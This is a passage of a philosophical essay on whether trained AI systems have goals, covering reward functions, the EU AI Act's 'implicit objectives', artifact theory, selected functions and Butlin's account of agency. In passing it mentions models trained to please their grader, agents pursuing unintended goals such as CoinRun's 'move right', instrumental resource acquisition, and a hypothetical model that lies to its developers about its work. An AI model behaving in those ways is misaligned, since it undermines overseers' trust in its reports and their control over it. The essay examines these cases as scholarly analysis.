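Some familiar goals violate these axioms. Abel and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks that happiness and justice can't be measured on one scale, whereas completeness requires that person to compare them. They also note that independence excludes some attitudes to risk, as the economist Maurice Allais showed. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Ranking the options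 by expected value can't yield both preferences, whatever values we assign to the amounts of money.

Other limits come from what the reward can depend on. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) discusses an earlier theorem about Markov rewards, which depend only on the agent's current situation and not on how it got there. In every finite environment the theorem covers, there is a way to divide policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones so that no Markov reward ranks every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one.

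A small case shows why. A robot passes gate A and then gate B, and shows a red or green flag at each. Its owner doesn't mind which colour it shows, as long as both flags match. If the reward depends only on the gate and the flag, each policy's score is one number for gate A plus another for gate B. Writing V(RG) for the score of red followed by green, we get

$$V(RR) + V(GG) = V(RG) + V(GR)$$

because both sides add up the same four numbers. If both matching policies scored higher than both mismatched ones, the left side would be larger than the right, which is impossible. The owner can solve the problem by letting the reward at gate B depend on the flag at gate A, but then the reward is no longer Markov unless the robot's situation includes a record of the earlier flag.

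On another reading of "goal", the hypothesis is trivially true. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) observes that if the goal is just for the agent to follow a particular fixed policy, we can give it +1 whenever it takes the action the policy prescribes and −1 otherwise. This works for any fixed behaviour, however pointless. For example, a machine that always prints "q" maximises a reward for printing "q". So finding a reward function that fits a system's behaviour can't by itself show that the system has a goal.

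The numbers in a reward function also mean little on their own. If we double every reward in the coin game, the careful policy still beats the reckless one by the same ratio. Abel and Ho therefore compare rewards to the syntax of a language, and the preferences they express to its meaning. Two agents trained with different numbers may have been trained towards the same preferences.

If the reward hypothesis held without exception, designers could write down a reward for any goal they have in mind. Training on that reward still might not produce a system that shares the goal.

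### Why several stages have no single objective

So far R has stood for one quantity, but developers train a language model in stages with different objectives. Each later stage starts from the weights the previous one produced, and the final weights need not be the best for any of the objectives.

Suppose a network has a single weight, w. In stage one, the loss is w², and training continues until w reaches the minimum at 0. In stage two, the loss is (w − 4)², which is lowest at 4, but the developers stop a quarter of the way there, at w = 1. This final weight minimises neither loss, nor their sum, which is lowest at 2. If the developers had used the second loss first, trained until w was 4, and then gone a quarter of the way towards 0, they would have ended at 3. The final weight therefore depends on the order of the stages and on when each one stopped, which a list of the objectives doesn't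 include.

The order of training stages can also matter because, in reinforcement learning, a model can earn rewards only for things it tries. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, by the AI alignment group Geodesic, illustrates how the strategies a model tries at the start can determine which solution it ends up with. Because those strategies come from earlier stages, Geodesic pays particular attention to the state of a model just before its main round of reinforcement learning.

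We can say exactly what the objective was at each stage of training, but no single quantity R covers the whole sequence, so we can't ask whether the finished model has R as a goal. One could call whatever the developers hoped to get from the sequence its single objective, but that is their intended purpose, and no line of the training code optimizes for it directly.

### Explicit and implicit objectives in the EU AI Act

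Lawmakers use "objective" more broadly than engineers do. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) includes the phrase "explicit or implicit objectives" in its definition of an AI system, and so does Article 3(1) of the European Union's AI Act. The Act defines an AI system as, among other things, a machine-based system that "for explicit or implicit objectives" infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The Act applies only to systems that meet this definition.

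The European Commission explains explicit and implicit objectives in its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (adopted July 2025). Explicit objectives are clearly stated goals that the developer encodes directly into the system, for example as a cost function or a cumulative reward. Implicit objectives are unstated goals that people can deduce from the system's behaviour or underlying assumptions. They may arise from the training data or from the system's interaction with its environment.

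The Act treats a system's objectives separately from its intended purpose. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, allows the two to differ. Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as set out in material such as the instructions, sales literature and technical documentation. In the Commission's example, the objectives of a company's virtual assistant may be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately and with few failures, while its intended purpose may be to help a particular department with certain tasks.

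An inspector can find the intended purpose in the provider's documents and the explicit objectives in the code. The Commission's description of objectives as "internal to the system" is slightly odd, since a cost function typically belongs to the training code and isn't used when the finished network runs. But the Commission also divides a system's life into a building phase and a use phase, citing a 2024 OECD memorandum on the definition, and says that an element of the definition need not be present in both phases. A cost function used only in the building phase can therefore count as an objective.

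Implicit objectives are much harder to establish, and the Commission's guidelines don't give a usable test for finding out which goal a system has. They don't specify how much behaviour an inspector should examine, in what range of situations, or how to choose when several objectives fit. An inspector who watched the CoinRun agent only on its training levels could deduce either "get the coin" or "reach the right-hand end", and the guidelines don't require them to move the coin to find out which. "Underlying assumptions" is no clearer, because a network doesn't come with a list of its assumptions.

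A system trained by machine learning has a loss or reward, so on the European Commission's account it already has an explicit objective. Deciding whether it falls under the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system therefore probably doesn't require identifying an implicit objective. The difficult questions about the Act's scope are mostly about other elements of the definition, such as whether the system infers how to produce its outputs. The Commission also warns against applying the definition mechanically, and its guidelines are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

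Still, the Commission's account allows an implicit objective to come from the data without anyone having chosen it, so a machine's objectives aren't limited to what its makers had in mind. On this account, the CoinRun agent could have "move right" as an implicit objective, the reward for the coin as an explicit one, and the demonstration of a failure as its intended purpose, all at once.

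## Artifacts and the intentions of their makers

The European Commission's account allows a machine to have an objective that nobody chose. This is hard to reconcile with a common view in the philosophy of artifacts, that what kind of thing an artifact is depends on what its maker intended. If the same is true of machines' goals, a "goal" that nobody intended is only a defect or a by-product, and it is wrong to call it the system's goal.

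The usual definition of an artifact, which philosophers associate with Risto Hilpinen, is an object that someone made intentionally, by modifying some material, for a purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of what each of these three conditions excludes. Wood shavings are a by-product that the carver did not set out to make. A stick that someone throws for a dog serves a purpose, but nobody has modified it. If you tear up a sheet of paper for no particular reason before throwing it away, you have modified it intentionally, but the scraps have no purpose.

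### Thomasson's condition

Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, proposes that something belongs to a particular kind of artifact, such as cups or chairs, only if it is the product of a largely successful intention to make something of that kind. The maker must have a substantive concept of the kind, which must largely match that of some earlier group of makers, if there were any. The maker must also try to realise this concept by giving the object the features that matter for belonging to the kind.

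The maker's concept has to be substantive because a bare intention to make "one of these" gives the maker nothing to aim at. In Thomasson's example, an inventor says she is making a whitzool but can't explain what one is, and we would suspect that she was just messing around. The concept also has to be roughly the right one. A madman who pushes dirt into a tiny pile and calls it a chair hasn't made a chair, because his idea of chairs has too little in common with that of other chair-makers. But the maker need not intend the usual function, since a carpenter can build a chair purely for show.

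"Largely" leaves room for bad workmanship. If a potter tries to make a cup and the wheel flings wet clay at the walls, there is no cup. If the result is roughly cup-shaped but leaks through a gap, she may have made a deformed cup. This makes the condition vague, which Thomasson accepts because our words for artifacts are vague too.

One consequence is that makers can't be badly wrong about the nature of what they make. If potters think of cups as hollow vessels for holding drinks, cups can't turn out to be something quite different, because an object that didn't largely fit its maker's concept of a cup wouldn't be a cup. Chemists can be badly wrong about the nature of gold, because it doesn't depend on anyone's concept of gold.

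The protection covers only makers, and it is weaker for loosely defined kinds such as bottles, where the makers' concept has changed over the generations. It also doesn't guarantee that people have made what they think they have. The philosopher James Nelson imagined discovering that pencils are devices aliens use to monitor us, and that the aliens have tricked us into believing that pencils write. Thomasson answers that in this story the aliens are the real makers and there are no pencils. The people in the pencil factory are wrong to think they have made anything, but they can still be right about what a pencil would be.

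Hilary Kornblith doubts that makers have a special role in determining what an artifact is. When people stop using a type of object as its makers intended, the users' concept of it seems to determine what it is. He also suggests that people learn what a thing is through familiarity with it, which users can have as well as makers.

Lynne Rudder Baker agrees with Thomasson that artifacts depend on intentions but connects them more closely to function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that a stop sign comes into existence only when someone who understands what stop signs are for, and knows how to make one, intends to make one for that purpose and more or less succeeds. If a cosmic ray happened to turn a sheet of scrap metal red with white lettering, the result would not be a stop sign.

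### Sawdust, surplus widgets and saccharin

Sawdust is only a minor problem for these accounts. The carpenter produces it while working intentionally but doesn't set out to make it, and Hilpinen classifies it as "residue", somewhere between artifacts and natural objects. Other unintended products look much more like artifacts, and Ryan Miller uses two of them to argue against Thomasson. In the first example, a factory machine that someone should have switched off makes an extra widget, which nobody intended but which is as much a widget as the one before it. The second is saccharin, an artificial sweetener. Constantin Fahlberg, who discovered it, had no concept of an artificial sweetener and was trying to make a coal-tar compound for topical use.

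Thomasson can probably account for the widget. She counts the designers of manufacturing machinery as makers, and they intend whatever comes off the line to be a widget, even if nobody wanted this particular one. In *Artifacts and Mind-Dependence*, Juvshik (2021) likewise looks for an indirect intention behind the simple programs that run an automated frozen-yogurt factory.

Juvshik explains accidental cases by appealing to appropriation, in which someone turns an existing object into an artifact by adopting it for a lasting use. Suppose that Sophie accidentally knocks over some wood and a jar of glue, and the pieces stick together in the shape of a chair. They become a chair only when she takes them indoors to sit on. Similarly, Spencer Silver was trying to invent a strong adhesive and got a weak one. About ten years later, Art Fry decided to put it on the back of small pieces of paper.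 On this approach, saccharin became a sweetener when somebody first decided to sweeten food with it. The defence is plausible, but it means that the relevant intention can come after the object exists and from someone who had no part in producing it.

Miller drops the requirement that someone intended to produce the object, and instead counts something as an artifact if and only if the best answer to "What is it?" names a kind whose application and co-application conditions depend only on human purposes. "Bed" names such a kind, unlike "water", because nobody could say what makes something a bed without mentioning how people sleep. People can't turn something into an artifact just by calling it one, since a pile of rocks will be uncomfortable to sleep on even if they call it a bed. A piece of driftwood that holds bottles in someone's kitchen is a wine rack, while a similar piece lying under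 the sand offshore is just driftwood. The surplus widget and the saccharin both qualify as artifacts without our having to look for a hidden intention.

### The model, its purpose and its learned goal

A trained model is an artifact on all three accounts. It meets Thomasson's conditions because its developers set out to make a chatbot or a game-playing agent, have a substantive concept of such a thing and usually succeed. Baker also expects them to know how to make one. They know which training procedures produce working chatbots, although they couldn't write out the weights by hand. Similarly, people made bread for thousands of years before anyone understood yeast, and the environmental philosopher Steven Vogel argues that every builder relies on processes they did not design. On Miller's account, a chatbot is an artifact because what counts as a chatbot depends on what people want to do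 with one.

On Thomasson's and Baker's accounts, outsiders can't easily correct the makers about an artifact's intended purpose, because that purpose is part of what the makers have in mind. If a company built a model to answer customers' questions, watching the model won't reveal that the company built it for something else. On Miller's account, users have more say, so if nearly everyone used the model for homework, "homework helper" might become the best description of what it is.

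Learned goals are harder to classify. Researchers sometimes deliberately train a particular goal into a model, as Højmark and colleagues did when they made models that tried to please the grader. If people can make goals, that one is an artifact by Thomasson's standard. But nobody set out to make Langosco and colleagues' maze agent prefer colour to shape, so that preference is not an artifact. Baker's account gives the same results. The CoinRun agent is a less clear example of an unintended goal than it seems, because the researchers were hoping for an agent that ignored the moved coin.

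On Miller's account, whether a goal is an artifact depends on the concept of a goal, not on how that particular goal came about. Whether a fox is after the hens doesn't depend on human purposes. If "goal" means the same for networks as for foxes, then no learned goal is an artifact, including those that researchers deliberately trained in. If AI researchers have a special concept of a goal that depends only on their purposes, all learned goals might be artifacts.

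A goal can exist without being an artifact, as sawdust does. Thomasson's intention condition for artifacts would rule out unintended goals only if "goal", said of a machine, were what she calls an essentially artifactual term, one that necessarily applies to intended products and only to them, considered as such. She contrasts "chair", which is such a term, with "seconds", the trade word for mis-made goods. All seconds are artifacts, but people call them seconds because of a feature that their makers did not intend. A model with a misgeneralized goal could likewise be an artifact that we describe by an unintended feature. Someone who thinks that a machine's goals must be intended therefore needs a further argument about the word "goal".

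### What developers say they are trying to make

AI companies have published detailed accounts of the character they want their models to have, and these are good evidence of their intentions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a target and a statement of intended behaviour, usually looking up to three months ahead. OpenAI wrote the Spec mainly for people to read. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends Claude to have. Anthropic also uses the constitution in training, so it helps to carry out those intentions as well as recording them. Several Claude models are listed as authors, and whether they could be makers in Thomasson's sense depends on whether a model can intend anything.

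A company can state one goal for itself and a different one for its model. OpenAI writes that benefiting humanity is its own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. It wants them to follow a chain of command that ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users.

Developers may also be unsure what they ought to be aiming for. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, quotes a passage in which Anthropic says that parts of its current thinking may come to look "deeply wrong". Anthropic's staff could still have a substantive concept of what they are making, because Thomasson allows ideas to develop during the work, as long as the makers at some stage have a concept against which they can judge the product.

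It is difficult to judge whether makers have largely succeeded, as Thomasson's condition requires. Suppose a company's document makes 200 demands on a model's behaviour, and the model meets 195 of them. That is a large success by proportion, but the five failures might include lying to the developers about its work. Thomasson's leaky cup fails at the main thing cups are for and may still be a cup. Likewise, a model could be largely successful as an assistant, and so genuinely be one, while having a goal that its makers would hate. We can use her condition to judge whether the makers have made the kind of thing they meant to make, but safety researchers need to know about each important feature separately.

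The standard also changes over time. OpenAI's Model Spec Evals test as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. OpenAI reports that newer models broadly do better than older ones, but notes a small effect from measuring older models against more recent policies. On Thomasson's account, we should compare an older model with what its makers wanted when they made it. When training accidentally teaches behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, OpenAI says it works to change either the behaviour or the Spec. Changing the Spec resembles Juvshik's appropriation, since the company adopts something it first produced by accident. The behaviour might then count as intended, but the original intention would still have failed.

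Neither company claims complete success. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's outputs might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals, and promises in the preface to *Claude's Constitution* to be open about where Claude's behaviour departs from what the company intended. OpenAI lists several causes of such gaps, including that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, much as the CoinRun agent did. This matters especially for Anthropic because its intentions cover Claude's values as well as its behaviour, so a high score on behavioural tests would not be enough to show that they had been fulfilled.

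### Whether surprise shows that a goal is not an artifact

These gaps suggest an argument that learned goals are not artifacts. Artifact kinds are distinguished by their makers' privileged knowledge of them. Developers are often surprised by what their systems pursue, so they lack this knowledge of learned goals.

But the privilege Thomasson gives makers concerns what it takes to be a K, while the surprise is usually about a particular system. A potter who is surprised that her new cup leaks has not learned that she was wrong about what cups are. Similarly, a developer may know what it would be for a model to aim at the grader's approval and still be surprised that this model does. Thomasson also leaves makers much to discover about the effects of their products. Printers could know what a printing press was without foreseeing its influence on religion in Europe.

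For the same reason, the privilege doesn't help a developer who announces that a model aims to be helpful. The announcement amounts to a claim that the training worked, and Thomasson's account doesn't give anyone special knowledge of whether it did. The developer could be mistaken, as Nelson's pencil-makers were.

Surprise is better evidence that nobody intended the result, but it is still imperfect. A carpenter expects to make sawdust without intending to, and a novice baker may be surprised when her cake rises as she intended. If we have independent reason to think that nobody set out to give a system a certain goal, and that nobody has adopted it since, Thomasson's condition implies that the goal is not an artifact. This repaired argument is sound if her condition is right, but it doesn't use the makers' privilege, and it doesn't apply to goals that researchers put there on purpose.

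### Goals that belong to people

Some philosophers think that even the goals a machine acquires by learning are really human ones. In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Elena Popa starts from Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of a minimal agent as something that is distinct from its environment and acts in it on its own, according to a goal or norm. Popa accepts that some AI systems fit this definition, but she argues that the goal belongs to the people who research, design and approve the system, and that any goals the system sets for itself are sub-goals that serve theirs.

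Her main example is an app that monitors its users' mental health. When the information is ambiguous, the app overestimates the risk of self-harm. We can explain why this makes sense if we know that the designers wanted to encourage people to seek help, but not from the workings of the software alone.

Popa wants to keep responsibility with people. Andreas Matthias argues that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", because nobody has enough control over what the machines do to be answerable for it. Popa thinks the gap appears only when we leave out human goals. If a rover on Mars learns new ways to explore and falls into a hole, the fall defeats the goal of exploring, and the engineers should design the next rover to avoid or survive such falls. If a toy robot learns to race around the apartment and injures a child, it may have served the goal of entertaining the child, but it violated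 a safety norm that its designers should have taken into account.

In these examples, the machine either fails to achieve the designers' goal or achieves it in a harmful way. The CoinRun agent's behaviour is different, because running past the coin is not a sub-goal of getting it. Calling the behaviour a failure also doesn't explain why the agent failed in the same competent way in level after level. In Brown and Young's mazes, each agent's own preferences predicted most of its choices between objects, and what the researchers wanted would not have predicted them. This counts against a reply Popa could make, that there is only a mismatch with the design and no further goal.

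Her conclusion about responsibility doesn't require the claim about ownership, because people can be responsible for a system that has goals of its own. If a dog chases sheep, for example, its owner may have to pay for the damage, although chasing the sheep was the dog's goal and not the owner's.

Willem Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, also places the source of an AI system's ends outside it. Aristotle held that natural things have a source of change within themselves, which artifacts as such lack. A wooden bed burns because it is wood, not because it is a bed. Being used for sleep is an end that people have imposed on the wood. In Fourie's view, AI systems are complex artifacts on which people impose ends through design, training and deployment, and ends from different sources can conflict.

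This account can explain some goals that nobody specified. Aristotle called something hypothetically necessary if a given end requires it, as a house requires bricks and beams. Likewise, if developers train a system to plan far ahead and then deploy it where resources are scarce, it may have to acquire resources to do its job, even if no designer mentioned them. AI safety researchers call such aims instrumental goals. Fourie concludes that people should manage them, for example by shortening the system's planning horizon, and should not expect to remove them like bugs. He thinks other such goals arise by accident, when independent causes combine without anyone planning it. Aristotle's example is a man who goes to the market and meets by chance someone who owes him money.

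Hypothetical necessity covers only the means to an existing end, and running past the coin was not a means to getting it. The remaining explanation is accident, which may well describe how the CoinRun agent came to move right but poorly describes what it did afterwards. Aristotle reserved chance for things that happen neither always nor for the most part, whereas this agent generally ran right, with no one directing it.

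If Fourie said that training imposed "move right" as well, an imposed end would just be one that something outside the system caused it to have. Evolution imposed ends on animals in that sense, without anyone having those ends in mind.

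## Functions that come from selection, and how goals differ from them

Evolution produces things that have functions, although nobody planned them. A bird's wings are for flying, and a wing too damaged to fly fails to perform its function. If training shapes networks in a similar way, a network or its parts could have functions that no developer had in mind. A function alone would not give the network a goal, since a heart has the function of pumping blood but has no goals. Anyone who wants to derive goals from selection has to explain what a system needs besides a function to have a goal.

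### How a thing can be for something

Birds have wings today because earlier wings kept their ancestors in the air, and those ancestors left more offspring. On a mainstream view in the philosophy of biology, this history makes flying the function of wings. We can call this a selected function. A thing's selected function is what it is supposed to do because earlier effects of that kind explain why it exists or persists.

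Ruth Millikan applies the same idea to artifacts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, she holds that a thing has a "direct proper function" if earlier things of its kind were copied because of some effect they had. Manufacturers kept making can openers because earlier ones opened cans, so a can opener that has rusted solid is still for opening cans.

Millikan adds "derived proper functions" to cover new things, which have no history of selection. A chameleon on an unusual surface may turn a shade of brown that no chameleon has had before. The shade is still for camouflage, because the mechanism that produced it has the direct function of matching the chameleon to its surroundings. She thinks intentions work similarly. Their direct function is to bring about what the person intends, so the first can opener was for opening cans even if it didn't work.

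A newly trained network is like the new shade of brown. Engineers keep using learning algorithms that have produced networks that score well, so Millikan's theory suggests that a new network has the derived function of scoring well on the objective its engineers chose. If so, the CoinRun agent's function was to get coins, and it failed to perform that function when it ran past one.

Crawford Elder and Beth Preston give intentions a smaller role. Elder thinks that many artifacts belong to "copied kinds", as cats' whiskers do. Whiskers and floor lamps both have a distinctive shape and a usual place. Cats keep growing whiskers and people keep copying floor lamps because both help their owners get around in the dark. Someone has to intend to make each lamp, but Elder argues that the history of copying determines what the lamp-maker does. The theory doesn't cover everything people make, since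 neckties don't seem to have a proper function.

Preston keeps Millikan's direct functions and drops the derived ones. She argues that people form the intention to make plates only in cultures that already have plates, so copying produces the intention as much as it produces the plates. She also recognises a second kind of function, which depends on what a thing does now. A plate under a potted plant functions as a saucer, and a stack of plates can press the water out of tofu. Here she follows Robert Cummins, who identifies the function of a part with its causal role in a larger system.

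Karen Neander treats artifacts differently from organisms. She thinks an artifact gets its function as soon as someone selects it for an effect they believe or hope it will have, so a woman who hammers in a nail with the heel of her shoe has given the heel a function. In Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas's stricter theory, designers work out a plan for using the artifact, have good reason to think the plan will succeed, and pass it on to users.

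Cummins's proposal is the easiest of these to apply to a trained network, because researchers could find out what a component does without knowing anything about its training. But it makes malfunction hard to explain. If a component stops detecting walls and starts sending the agent into them, it has a new causal role, and the theory gives no reason to treat the old role as the correct one. Selection theories can explain malfunction, but they have trouble with prototypes that don't work, which have neither a history of copying nor a useful present role. Nearly every trained network is a prototype in this sense, unless learning within a single system can count as selection.

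### Learning as selection

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that training can give a network functions through selection. Training preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects and changes those that don't, so we can explain why a network has its weights by citing the effects they had earlier in training.

Something can persist because of its effects without having a function. In Christopher Boorse's example, a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. Nicholas Shea avoids counting it as one by specifying which processes create functions, including natural selection and learning from feedback. Both build complex systems that can reliably bring about an outcome in varying circumstances. Butlin adds that learning mechanisms, unlike the gas leak, have functions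 themselves because evolution or engineers produced them.

The comparison with evolution is imperfect. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that mutations are random, while a learning algorithm moves the weights in the direction of lower loss. This difference probably doesn't matter for functions. The algorithm works out the direction from the effects of the current weights, so those effects still help to explain which weights the network ends up with.

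### Dretske's conditions and AlexNet

If parts of networks can have functions, the question about the heart becomes pressing. Butlin approaches it through Fred Dretske's theory of agency, and treats having a goal and being an agent as the same thing. Dretske's theory sets three conditions for an output to be an action:

1. Some internal state of the system is correlated with a feature of the environment.
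2. The system learns to produce the output when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state is correlated with that feature.

Suppose a bird learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. The bird sometimes pecks at the pellets, finds them tasty, and learns to peck whenever its visual system is in that state. It would not have learned this if the state had occurred regardless of whether pellets were there. Dretske concludes that the state now represents red pellets and that the bird's pecking is an action.

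The requirement to learn excludes thermostats, which respond to low temperatures because someone built them to. It also excludes the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour in midsummer. Daniel Dennett asked why learning should matter so much, when evolution or a designer could set up the same connections. Butlin suggests that an agent needs some independence from the information that went into making it, but he admits that this isn't a full answer and grants Dretske the point.

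His own complaint is that the theory counts too many things as having goals. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. In training, it gave each category a probability for each picture, and the algorithm then adjusted its weights to make the correct label more probable. After enough pictures, some pattern of activity inside the network correlates with pandas and causes the network to answer "panda", and the pattern came to have this effect because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, yet it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything and only performs a function, as the heart does.

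### How credit passes back

During training, the algorithm gave AlexNet the right answer after every picture, and AlexNet's answers had no effect on which picture came next. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the agent's action helps determine the situation it faces next, and the reward doesn't indicate which action it should have taken. The agent may have to give up reward now to reach a situation where it can earn more later.

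Butlin's main example is DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games at a human level from the pixels on the screen and the score. DQN learns by a method called Q-learning. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of how much reward will follow if it takes action a in situation s, and after each move it changes the estimate in the direction of an error:

$$R + \gamma\, Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

R is the reward the agent has just received, γ is the discount factor, and Q(s′, a′) is its estimate of the best action's value in the new situation. The error is positive if the agent's last action turned out better than it had estimated.

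Suppose an agent starts in a room with two doors. The left door gives 3 points and ends the game. The right door gives no points but leads to a second room, where a button gives 10 points and ends the game. The discount factor is 0.9, all estimates start at zero, and the agent corrects each estimate by the whole error (a learning rate of 1).

The first time the agent goes through the right door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0, so its estimate for the door stays at zero. It then presses the button. The error is 10 + 0 − 0, and its estimate for the button rises to 10. The second time it goes through the right door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0, so its estimate for the door rises to 9, even though going through the door has never directly earned it a point. The left door is worth only 3, so an agent that picks the highest estimate will now go right.

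Credit for the button has passed back to the door. In a longer game, it would pass back one step further with each repetition. But the agent has to try the right door twice. If it tried each door once and then always chose the higher estimate, it would compare 3 with 0 and go left forever. To avoid this, such programs usually make some choices at random.

Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value and adds it to Dretske's conditions. On his view, a system is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs selectively because of a process that includes learning, and that process meets two further requirements. The process must use information about how outputs affect later inputs and work to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode of interaction. AlexNet's training meets neither requirement.

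The agent doesn't need to represent where its actions lead. In Monte Carlo control, it plays many complete games, records how much reward followed each action, and then prefers the actions with the higher averages. Butlin counts this as enough, because each action's effects influence the averages. He excludes programs that only learn which of several slot machines pays best, because pulling a lever doesn't change the situation the program faces next. He also excludes programs that find the best route through an environment their programmers have fully described to them, because these programs learn nothing.

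A system whose weights no longer change is still an agent on this view, because its past learning still explains what it does. Butlin argues that a condition about the present, such as whether the system reasons before it acts, would miss the difference between AlexNet and DQN, because neither does much reasoning about a given output. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, however, Butlin (2023) gives reasoning a role in a more demanding kind of agency. He argues that systems which use a model of their environment to search ahead can reasonably be said to act for reasons.

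### The supervised mimic

Suppose researchers record what a fully trained DQN does in every situation that comes up in a game, then use supervised learning to train a second network to choose the same actions. Butlin holds that the second network is not an agent, even though it plays exactly as DQN does and earns the same long-delayed points.

In his view, the important difference is how each network learned to play this way. DQN learned from the results of its moves, while the mimic learned only by comparing its answers with the recorded ones. The mimic's training would have worked equally well on recordings of someone pressing buttons at random. The value of a move explains why it was in the recordings but played no other part in the mimic's training.

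This is the most contestable part of Butlin's account. The two networks would behave the same way, at least in the situations the recordings cover. A safety researcher could predict what the mimic would do next just as well by assuming that it was trying to score points. If the recordings left gaps, the networks might behave differently in new situations, and the difference in their training would then be useful evidence of that. But Butlin thinks that their histories matter even if their behaviour doesn't differ.

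### Language models in 2022 and since

Butlin applied his condition to GPT-3 and PaLM, two large language models of the time, and concluded that they were not agents in their basic form. In pre-training, the text supplies the correct next word, and the model's prediction doesn't affect what text it sees next. The model therefore can't learn to choose a word because of what that word will make possible later. In use, the model's outputs do become part of its input, so planning ahead would help, but pre-training did not reward it.

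Some philosophers doubt that pre-training gives models functions that concern the world outside the text. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) finds it hard to identify any such function in pre-training. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) looks for other sources of such functions, including the reinforcement learning that developers use to tune chatbots to human judgements.

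Whether that tuning meets Butlin's condition depends on what counts as a step. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a single-step decision problem, because the episode ends after one response. In that description, it resembles the slot machines, since a response doesn't affect the next prompt. But a response consists of many tokens, each becomes part of the input for the next, and the score depends on all of them. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of lecture slides on Butlin's later work, he accepts that this tuning makes a chatbot sensitive to instrumental value from token to token, but notes that developers train it on single prompts, not whole conversations. He considers chatbots without this tuning borderline, because they may be able to learn from the text they are given.

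Developers now also train models on tasks with many steps. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on checkable outcomes as a core technique for training agents that act over many turns. In the software tasks in the *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), a model reads logs, runs tests, edits files and submits a change to the code. The reward depends on the outcome of the whole attempt. A command that only prints an error message gets no reward of its own, but training makes the model more likely to use it if attempts that include it tend to succeed. This kind of training resembles Monte Carlo control, which Butlin considers sufficient for agency.

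*T1* (2026) describes a 122-billion-parameter model whose developers trained it to carry out long tasks by typing commands into a computer. Its actions have lasting effects, so a file it deletes early in a task is still missing when it needs that file later. The developers first rewarded only complete success, but the model never did better than one they had trained on examples. They then rewarded it for the number of checks its work passed, and used a critic, as in the CoinRun training. The critic estimates future reward, so a useful early command can get credit before the task is finished, much as the right-hand door did.

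These models seem to meet Butlin's condition, so his verdict on GPT-3, though right by his own standard, doesn't apply to them. That doesn't mean everything they do is an action. Butlin says that systems become agents gradually, as this kind of learning comes to explain more of their behaviour. Pre-training probably still explains most of a model's grammar, while its habit of running the tests before submitting a change may be largely due to reinforcement learning.

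Some of today's models are also quite like the supervised mimic. Developers often train a model on records of another model's successful work, and *SENTINEL* (2026) contrasts this kind of imitation with learning from interaction. If the records come from a model trained by reinforcement learning, the student may do the same work in the same way without having a goal in Butlin's sense. *MLExpert* (2026) mentions a mixed case, Agents-A1, which learned partly by "on-policy distillation" from several teachers. In this method, the student produces its own outputs and learns to match the teachers' preferences at each step. Those outputs affect what the student sees next, but the usual form of the method corrects it for differing from a teacher, not for failing at the task. Many developers combine these methods, so applying Butlin's condition to a commercial model would require detailed training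 records that companies rarely publish.

### Hearts, spiders and a man from a swamp

On Butlin's account, the heart has no goals, even though natural selection shaped it, because it does not learn which of its beats lead to better results later. Butlin also holds that goals belong to whole systems that interact with an environment over time, and the heart is only a part of such a system.

Animals with innate skills are a harder test for Butlin's condition. A spider lays the first threads of its web so that it can attach later ones, and it may wait hours for an insect. If it builds the web entirely by instinct, learning doesn't explain the order of its steps, and the condition implies that building the web is not an action. Yet many people would more readily say that the spider has a goal than that DQN does. Dennett put the same question to Dretske, and Butlin's decision to leave it aside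 weakens his proposal here. He acknowledges that he has not tested the proposal on biological cases, and that it would count against the proposal if most animals turned out not to be agents.

A well-known thought experiment also challenges theories that rely on history. By pure chance, a perfect replica of an adult human emerges from a swamp, walks to the nearest town and orders lunch. Nothing about it results from selection or learning, so these theories imply that it has no functions, and Butlin's account implies that it isn't an agent either. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) discusses a similar implication, that such a creature's states would have no content, and calls it arguably a bad result. Butlin accepts that the replica isn't an agent, at least when it first appears.

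If a network's goal depends on its training history, a copy of a trained network on another machine has the same goal as the original, because the original's training explains the copy's weights. If a random number generator happened to produce the same weights, that network would have no goal, even though the two files would be identical and no test could tell the networks apart. This isn't a problem for someone who wants to know what a network's behaviour is supposed to achieve, since that may well depend on its past. But once we know the weights, the network's origin makes no difference to predicting what it will do.

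Butlin claims less than this criticism may suggest. His condition only distinguishes systems that have goals from things that merely have functions. He says that people use "goal" in several ways, and that he isn't describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal's behaviour to be goal-directed rather than habitual.

### When two outcomes always coincide

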